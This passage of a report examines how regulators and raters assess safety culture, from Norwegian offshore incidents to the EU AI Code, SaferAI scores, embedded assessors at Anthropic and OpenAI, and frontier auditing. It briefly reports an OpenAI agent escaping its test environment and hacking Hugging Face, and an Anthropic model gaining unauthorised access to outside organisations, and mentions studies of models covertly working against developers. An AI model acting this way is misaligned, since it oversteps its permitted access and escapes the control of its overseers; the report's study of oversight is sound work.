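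The Songa Endurance case has more to do with culture. In 2016 this drilling rig, working for Equinor (formerly Statoil), had a serious well-control incident. The auditor counted it among five serious incidents at Equinor operations between 2004, the year of the Snorre Alpha blowout, and 2016. Many of the underlying causes were the same. After three of the five, the regulator ordered the company to find out why its earlier improvements had not worked. Equinor's investigators concluded in 2016 that financial concerns had taken precedence over safety.

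The company kept having similar incidents and found that it had put money first, so if any company needed a legal duty to have a sound culture, it did. But an order under the culture rule would probably have worked no better than the other orders, because the regulator would still have had to go and see whether anything had changed. The auditor found that the regulator trusted the company's plans too much.

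The audit also shows a weakness in Grote and Weichbrodt's alternative. The regulator knew that Equinor's plant at Mongstad had repeated gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog. In 2016 it audited only the plant's system for managing maintenance, as Grote and Weichbrodt advise, and missed the danger because it did not check the condition of the equipment. Breaches of the regulations contributed directly to a serious gas leak later that year. A rule about maintenance is much clearer than a rule about culture, but someone still has to inspect the equipment.

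The auditor chose the four cases for their risk and importance, so they are not a fair sample. The auditor thought the regulator generally followed up incidents and workers' reports of concern well, and noted that safety in the industry had improved over many years. The regulator had begun checking companies' assurances more closely in 2017 and 2018, though mostly after something had gone wrong.

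### Whether a regulator can change a culture

In *How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture?*, Nævestad, Hesjevoll and Elvik (2021) reviewed studies from Norwegian petroleum alongside others from aviation, shipping, rail and road transport. They identified at least six links between a regulator's attempt to influence culture and a fall in accidents, and found that the attempt can fail at any of them. The table applies these links to the Norwegian rule.

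| Link | What happened in Norway |
|---|---|
| From the rule to the regulator's staff | Engineers were unsure how to use it, then gradually saw some value in it |
| From the regulator to companies | Companies bought programmes aimed at individuals |
| From managers to employees | Unknown, since the main study interviewed no front-line workers |
| Between shared ways of thinking and acting | Unknown |
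| From culture to safe behaviour | Unknown |
| From behaviour to accidents | Unknown |

A chain this long weakens the effect of even a good rule. If each of the six links independently had an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). At 90% per link, it would hold about 53% of the time. The real links are not independent, since a regulator with confused inspectors will probably get confused replies from companies. But the arithmetic helps to explain why a regulator can do its own work well and still see no change in the accident figures.

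The review is more useful for identifying where attempts to regulate safety culture can fail than for estimating how often they succeed. Its aim was to map the existing studies and build a model from them, not to measure how many accidents regulators had prevented. Those studies include few controlled comparisons, and researchers measure culture in so many ways that their results are hard to combine.

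A regulator can also influence culture without a rule like Norway's. Nævestad and Hesjevoll compared experience in Norwegian petroleum, North American rail and nuclear power, and counted five strategies based on rules and six based on advice. The strategies include auditing culture, providing information, and helping companies to measure their own culture. Grote and Weichbrodt's objections apply mainly to the strategies based on rules. The objection that a requirement is too vague to comply with, for example, hardly applies to a free questionnaire.

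The most striking success came from an advisory programme that a transport regulator sponsored in the American railway industry. Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026) describe it in *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration. Workers gave one another feedback on unsafe behaviour, a group analysed and resolved the safety problems that came up, and managers had leadership training. At-risk behaviour fell by 80%, and derailments and other incidents fell by 81%. Trust between workers and managers also improved.

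Those effects are very large, but there are reasons for caution. Companies that volunteer for such a programme are usually ready to change, and railways often start one after a bad year, when the figures would probably have improved anyway. Incidents can also seem to fall because people report fewer of them, although that is less likely for derailments, which are hard to hide. Like behaviour-based safety, the programme used feedback between workers, but unlike Norway's early programmes, it also dealt with the problems workers raised and trained their managers.

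Beckel and colleagues warn that many attempts to change safety culture fail. They found no suitable study of how to improve two of the ten traits in the model that the FAA uses, decision-making and a questioning attitude. Both are among the traits a regulator would most want to see in the people who planned the work at Snorre Alpha. They also cite a study of 70 countries, in which airlines had better safety records where regulation was stricter and the authorities enforced it. That fits Grote and Weichbrodt's advice to stick to rules, but countries with strict aviation regulators also tend to be richer and have better airports.

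In the United States, the FAA can no longer leave culture alone. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required it to monitor safety culture both in the companies it oversees and in the agency itself.

### The regulator's own culture

Congress had good reason to include the agency. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX crashes thought the FAA's own safety culture was in decline. Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster was harsher, saying that the regulators had failed to put public safety ahead of "their own institutional wellbeing". The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Methods for Assessing and Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Regulatory Body* (2021) argues that regulators deeply influence the culture of the companies they oversee, whether or not they mean to, through their daily work and the importance they give to safety. If so, no regulator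 can really leave culture alone, because even one that never mentions it shows companies what it cares about by what it asks to see.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024) describes how this happens, drawing on a working group's 49 interviews with 60 experienced people from regulators and nuclear companies in 13 countries. Interviewees said that regulators do harm when they concentrate on trivial matters or apply rules inconsistently. A regulator that acts too much like a police officer can weaken a company's sense that safety is its own responsibility, while one that acts too much like a coach can lose its independence. Small things also matter, such as whether visiting inspectors follow a plant's safety rules.

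Interviewees from regulators and companies gave much the same account in every country. The report attributes this partly to the industry's strong international networks, and people who attend the same meetings may well have learned the same phrases. The interviewers also belonged to a working group led by regulators, so company managers may have softened their criticism. Regulators plausibly influence companies' safety culture, but the group looked for earlier research and found no large published study of that influence in the nuclear industry.

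The report recommends that regulators give companies with a mature safety culture more freedom and use more prescriptive methods with the rest. To follow this advice, a regulator has to judge how mature each company's culture is, and Grote and Weichbrodt doubt that outsiders can do this reliably. At Mongstad, the Norwegian regulator gave Equinor more trust than the company had earned. A regulator could reduce this risk by basing a company's freedom on things an inspector can check, such as whether the company corrected the last five faults it said it had corrected.

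Few researchers have studied a regulator's culture from the inside. *Is a good reputation a dangerous thing?* (Clarke, Siegl and Holman, 2025) does so at a British regulator of a high-risk industry, which invited the researchers in. They read 68 documents, held 19 interviews and nine focus groups, and observed staff at work seven times. The regulator valued careful process, professionalism and independence, and all three supported its reputation, which was central to how it saw itself. A good reputation helps a regulator that relies on persuasion, because companies listen to it. But Clarke and colleagues warn that the drive to protect a reputation may also have a "dark side".

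Norway may be an example. Its regulator became very sparing with the concept of culture in accident reports after newspapers, companies and unions reacted badly. It had good reason to be cautious, because the reasoning in the 2002 report was weak, but it is hard to tell from outside whether that was its motive or whether it wanted to avoid another row. Inspectors notice which findings their managers welcome, just as the workshop's technicians notice who loses a bonus. If the company calls to complain angrily about an inspector's report on the bonus formula, and her manager asks her to stick to the training register next time, her colleagues will probably stick to it too.

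## What AI rules and company ratings ask about safety culture

Norway's offshore regulator has had a rule on safety culture since 2002 and has hardly ever enforced it. The EU now has a similar rule for artificial intelligence (AI), in a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models. The European Commission could not enforce the law behind the code until August 2026, so outsiders judging these companies' safety culture have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish. Some groups use those documents to rate the companies.

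### The EU's "healthy risk culture"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Act is vague about how to do this, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume a company complies with the Act if it follows the Code.

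Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, companies that sign promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". They also promise appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The Code's glossary defines "near miss" and "insider threats" but not "healthy risk culture".

"Balanced" is a weaker word than regulators have used elsewhere. INSAG wanted safety to be an overriding priority, and Congress wanted manufacturers such as Boeing to call it their highest priority. A company can at least balance safety with other aims and still release models. But a breach would be hard to prove, because a company can usually write a reasoned argument for releasing a model despite a worrying test result.

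The Code lists seven example signs of a healthy risk culture. The table gives them in shortened form, with suggestions for what a company could provide from its files and what someone would need to see to learn what the company does in practice. The "framework" is the company's frontier safety framework, a document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.

| Indicator in the Code | Paper evidence | Evidence of practice |
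|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the framework to staff | A message from the chief executive | What leaders did when the framework delayed a release |
| People can challenge decisions about systemic risk | A policy inviting challenge | Cases where someone objected, and what happened next |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | A bonus plan and an organisation chart | The pay and promotion of people who delayed a release |
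| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | A summary of the results | Response rates, separate results for safety teams, and interviews |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | A written procedure | Several reports followed from start to finish |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The annual notice | Little beyond the notice |
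| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | A policy forbidding retaliation | The later careers of people who did so |

The only indicator a company can fully meet with a document is the one about the whistleblower policy. It could come close on leadership, since the Code's example is leaders communicating the framework to staff. The others depend on what people do or feel. In this respect the Code improves on Rotterdam's colour ratings, which rewarded companies for having a culture programme.

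As with the three workshops, an average can still hide the group that matters most. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, 40 of whom assess systemic risks. If all 40 are afraid to raise concerns and 92% of the others are not, the company can truthfully report that 90% of its staff are comfortable raising concerns.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, interprets the indicator on retaliation as protecting employees who report to the authorities. On that reading, it would not cover an engineer who delays a release because a test result looks odd, tells only her manager, and gets a poor performance review. She would have to rely on the vaguer indicators about challenge and incentives.

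It is also unclear how many of the seven a company has to meet. Kodama and Chen present several as requirements, and a cautious company would probably treat them that way. But the Code calls them examples and joins them with "and/or", so a company that never surveyed its staff could argue that it had broken no promise. Measure 8.1, which covers responsibility for managing risk, is much firmer. A company is presumed to comply if it meets all four of the measure's conditions. One is that the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development, although smaller companies have more freedom.

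The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets both measures. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification, and gives a detailed checklist only for that measure. The culture measure gets less attention, although its wording is vaguer. This is defensible, because someone with the authority to delay a release can make it easier for others to object, and companies might have treated a detailed culture checklist as a formality.

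### Who signed, and what enforcement has involved

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the culture measure. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means, and it may face more requests for information, according to Commission guidelines cited by Kodama and Chen.

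The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

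So far, enforcement has mostly meant asking for information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the requests to leading developers covered cybersecurity, the physical protection of models, monitoring after release, outside evaluators' access, and what companies do with those evaluators' recommendations.

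None of these topics is culture itself, but the last is close to it, because a company that repeatedly ignores safety recommendations probably ignores its own staff's warnings too.

In the summer, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The same summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

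Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. If the companies are right to rely on that exemption, the Act would not cover the stage where culture may matter most, when staff decide whether an odd test result justifies a delay.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Reason would have called the second a question about a learning culture. The companies could answer it with a list of new procedures, but someone would then have to check whether anyone follows them. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties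 rest on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

That capacity is small. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. But assessing culture need not take many people. The Rotterdam researchers spent four researcher-days on site at each company, so ten AI developers would take about 40, plus analysis and travel. A lack of legal powers may be a bigger obstacle. The EU's rules on evaluations, contained in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, deal with access to models and the choice of independent experts. Access to a model can help evaluators establish what it can do, but not whether the engineers who built it are afraid to report a fault. The AI Office would probably need the company's consent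 to interview them.

The AI Office could more easily ask which releases someone on the safety team had opposed in the past year and what happened to each objection. The Code requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and show them to the Office on request. The public would probably not see the answer, since the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this as too little for outside scrutiny.

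### California's SB 53 and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets no requirements for safety culture. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

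*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, examines how to implement the law. California trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The report argues that this suits a fast-changing technology. Acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed, so it argues that the law should generate evidence for better rules later. It adds that California needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment. Some contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in the subject, including Anthropic and the state office that receives incident reports.

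California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. That choice matters for safety culture, even though the law doesn't mention culture. As with a railway's safety culture strategy, an official could check a specific promise, such as one to hold a safety drill every six months. But a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to keep them vague.

SB 53 probably does more for culture through its protections for employees. Large developers must let staff who work on risk report serious dangers anonymously, and must update them every month on what the company is doing about the report. At Boeing, people who raised concerns often never heard what happened as a result. The law also bans retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing risk for reporting that they reasonably believe their employer's activities create a specific and substantial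 danger of catastrophe. Other employees in California are protected if they report a breach of the law, but an engineer outside the safety team has less protection for reporting a reckless decision that is legal.

The internal reports go to the company, not the state. California does receive reports of serious incidents and summaries of some risk assessments, but neither would show whether staff trust the reporting channel. A regulator would have to ask staff to find that out.

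The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

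These reported commitments do not include culture either. The standards could still cover related matters, such as how a company handles staff concerns. On this timetable, the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards for controls are due. An auditor without an agreed standard is likely to start with whatever records the company already keeps.

### How three phrases become a score of 75%

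The most detailed public rating of frontier safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Nvidia, which develops AI models as well as chips, scored highest on the risk culture criterion, with 75%.

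To support this score, the paper cites three measures that Nvidia describes in its framework: "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers", interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs of risk, and "conducting regular safety drills".

For the governance criteria, one researcher compared each framework with a checklist and gave a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Under the scoring guide, a criterion earns 75% if the company addresses it well and in substantial detail, and "implementation appears thorough". Two other researchers then reviewed the scores for consistency. The scores measure how well each framework's text matched the checklist. The researchers did not attend drills or ask engineers about them, though the guide's wording might suggest to a casual reader that someone had looked at implementation.

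Of the three phrases, embedding practices in daily work commits Nvidia to the least, since it could mean almost anything. The interviews and drills are more specific, because they either take place or they don't. They also count elsewhere in the rating, where the drills help to explain Nvidia's 75% for its emergency procedures and the interviews help to explain its 50% for letting people challenge management. The three scores are therefore not independent signs of a good culture.

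Anthropic and xAI each scored 50% for risk culture, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic's score is based on compulsory training in information security. For xAI, the paper cites a tentative plan to survey employees about important future developments in AI. Such a survey could help the company anticipate risks, but it would not show whether an engineer who notices a fault is willing to report it.

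The rating has a separate criterion for speaking up, which is closer to what Reason meant by a reporting culture. Anthropic scored 90% on it for promising anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that could stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, also scored 90%. Both scores are relevant to culture because a company could do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

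Nvidia scored 16% overall, below the median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. If the researchers had judged Nvidia just one level lower on culture, it would have tied with Anthropic and xAI.

### The raters' defence

Stelling and colleagues say that they assess commitments, not conduct. A company may therefore score too low if it has good habits but a thin document, or too high if it has a detailed document but follows through poorly. As an example of the second problem, they cite xAI, whose framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Stelling and colleagues also rate whether a process exists on paper, not how good it is.

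Stelling and colleagues have several reasons for using frameworks anyway. Outsiders can read them, and a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. Using frameworks also treats companies more equally than SaferAI's first rating, which used all public documents and so could favour large companies that publish more. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with suggestions for improvement, so readers can see where they disagree. They disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.

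This is a good defence of the rating as a review of documents. It is less convincing for a criterion called risk culture, because a company's culture consists largely of things nobody writes down. Documents are much better evidence for most of the other criteria, such as whether a company has a risk committee.

The choice of documents can also affect a company's rating. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, 20% overall and Meta 21%. AI Lab Watch, another rating, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on frameworks, since other raters also give credit for things like safety research.

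### Culture in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers more than frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains. The late 2025 edition compares risk governance at eight companies in a table that includes a row on culture, which the institute sets beside Measure 8.3. The index grades companies by domain, so the row has no grade of its own.

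Most of the entries come from the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's describes its anonymous reporting channels and its teams working on safety research. OpenAI's mentions staff access to summaries of safety tests and a promise to investigate every report of a policy violation. The index found no mention of internal reporting or protection from retaliation in Google DeepMind's or Meta's frameworks. The entry for Z.ai, a Chinese developer without a published framework, lists its safety teams and their 20 to 30 technical staff.

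A blank or negative entry doesn't mean that a company has no reporting channel. Google's framework did not mention these protections, for instance, but Google had signed the EU Code and so had promised to promote a healthy risk culture. Z.ai's staff numbers show how much effort it puts into safety, but not whether those 20 to 30 people can delay a release.

The row also covers less than the measure next to it. It deals mainly with reporting channels, retaliation and access to information. It doesn't include results from anonymous staff surveys or how companies pay people who raise concerns, which the institute was unlikely to find in a framework. The comparison leaves out Nvidia, so readers can't use it to check the 75%.

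### What a reader can infer from a score

Nvidia's 75% is good evidence that its framework made more specific promises about risk culture than the other 11 did, but weak evidence that its engineers are more willing to report a problem, since a company with a poor culture could easily write the same sentences. The percentages are labels for levels on a scale, so the score does not mean that Nvidia has three quarters of a perfect culture or a culture one and a half times as good as Anthropic's.

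A very low score means a framework contains little or nothing about safety culture. The company may have a good culture that it never described. But SaferAI has told each company what is missing, and adding a few sentences takes little effort. If a company still leaves them out of the next version of its framework, it may be unwilling to make promises it could later be held to. That unwillingness is worth knowing about, though it might only reflect legal caution.

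Changes in a company's commitments may be more informative than its ranking. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. The EU Code requires signatories to keep a changelog of how and why they changed their frameworks, so the AI Office can ask about any commitment they drop. Ratings can also go out of date. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

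Ratings can also help auditors decide what to ask next. An outside auditor could ask Nvidia when it held its last three safety drills, what went wrong and what it changed afterwards. The auditor could then choose a few engineers without the company's help and ask them the same questions. The next step is to find out what outside assessors with access to AI companies can see.

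## What outside assessors can see inside AI companies

An auditor would need Nvidia's permission to ask its engineers about their last safety drill. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving that kind of permission to embedded assessors, outside evaluators who have continuing access similar to an employee's. These assessors mainly study AI models, and the terms of each agreement determine what they can learn and publish about the people who build the models.

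### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised access for evaluators who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help to assess both models and the way the company trains them. He compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). On 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

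OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Each has its own subject, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It has six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
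- Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation by its models.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It also expects to test the systems that monitor models.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

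The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can assessors interview staff freely? | Unclear | No, they must involve OpenAI before talking to anyone not on an approved list | Unclear, but the terms list models, tests and documents |
| Can they attend release decisions? | Unclear | Outside its four questions, which are all about models | Outside its subject |
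| Can they publish on culture? | Perhaps, since Amodei's promise covers safety practices | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Its report will be about OpenAI's tests |
| What can the company keep out? | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on unreleased models |

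Critics thought OpenAI had offered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff talk to one another (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

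The rule on staff remarks is the biggest obstacle to learning about culture. Apollo Research can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Under these terms, the Boeing panel would have needed the company's confirmation, or separate evidence such as a survey, to report that staff distrusted the Speak Up portal. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information was missing.

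These terms are still better than the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications before they appeared. Now Transluce has editorial control over its report, apart from the exclusions in the table, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. That record may reveal more about the company's culture than the test results do, because it will show how managers respond to inconvenient requests.

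### What METR has published

Three weeks after the October announcement, METR published two reports on Anthropic. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to AP (2026), the report found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list which evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

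In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out that Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher.

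Nobody could have found that difference by reading Anthropic's public documents. People inside the company had written down a doubt that the public sentence left out. The difference is small, companies simplify public reports for many reasons, and Anthropic did give METR the franker version. One sentence is weak evidence about a culture, and an assessor could learn more by comparing the public and private versions of several reports to see whether the public one is always the more reassuring.

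Assessors can also check how a company surveys its staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic survey of employees' use of its models. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk in question was very low. An assessor could check a safety climate survey for the same faults, although this survey did not measure safety climate.

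METR has also assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a single pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many such risks depend on a company's procedures, controls and norms as much as on the model. Unlike the Boeing panel, an assessor with access to four developers could ask staff at each the same questions.

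Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough for this. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Some social ties are probably unavoidable, because few people understand these models and many of them know one another. The power to withdraw access is a more serious problem for judging culture, because an assessor who criticised Anthropic's executives would need their permission to come back, whereas a bank can't refuse its supervisor access.

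Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### Dismissals and resignations

Some of the most detailed claims about culture at AI companies come from people who no longer work there. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had earlier brought in METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of that job.

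OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details. The researchers wrote in an open letter that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

The other researchers' accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece Koch wrote with two others who support whistleblowers. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says that she accidentally opened an executive email that an IT error had left available to her, and that she reported it within minutes.

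If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI fired someone who had reported her own honest mistake, and a just culture is supposed to prevent such firings. If the company's investigation found something worse, the dismissal could be consistent with a just culture. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and a researcher at OpenAI who has read both accounts may not know what the company would fire someone for. The approved list from November may help, because the people on it at least know they are allowed to talk to assessors.

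Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

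Resigning in protest means giving up a well-paid job, so it is a more credible sign of concern than an anonymous complaint. Robinson was also well placed to compare what OpenAI's safety reports said with what happened inside the company. But people who resign are a self-selected group. Those who stay may be happier with the company's safety, or may have the same doubts but need the income.

Counting public resignations doesn't reliably show how common safety doubts are inside a company. Suppose two developers are the same size. At the first, 200 employees have serious doubts about safety, and 1% of them resign publicly in a year. At the second, only 40 have such doubts, but 5% of them resign publicly, perhaps because they own fewer shares. Each company has two public resignations, although doubts are five times as common at the first.

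An assessor could correct for some of this by interviewing everyone who left a safety team in the past year, including those who left quietly, and a random sample of those who stayed. Specific claims are the easiest to follow up. There may be a record of why OpenAI fired Korbak, for example, but an assessor can't look up whether a culture is "broken".

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic approach. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against regulations, industry standards and its own policies. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models and makes decisions about safety. They could see governance records, interview staff, and study how the company trains models and allocates its computing power. Their access would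 depend on the scope of the audit and how sure they needed to be of their conclusions.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels:

- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems.
- At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risk across the company.
- Levels 3 and 4 would take even less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

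Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Even if those levels become feasible for computer systems, culture will be harder to assess at them, because an auditor can't verify an employee's answer the way she might verify a log of what a model did.

They treat safety culture as slow to change, so auditors would assess it periodically. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor the parts of a system that change daily. Periodic assessment suits a culture's underlying assumptions, but safety climate can change overnight. If an auditor had interviewed OpenAI's safety staff in September about how freely they talked to outsiders, the answers might have been out of date by the second week of October. Dismissing someone who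 raised concerns should probably trigger a review too.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. To address conflicts of interest, the paper calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also calls for standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and warns that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

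In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to argue that safety is a property of a whole system of people, incentives, organisations and technology. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed. They list audits that examine only models among the rituals that companies perform without asking how these lead to safer outcomes.

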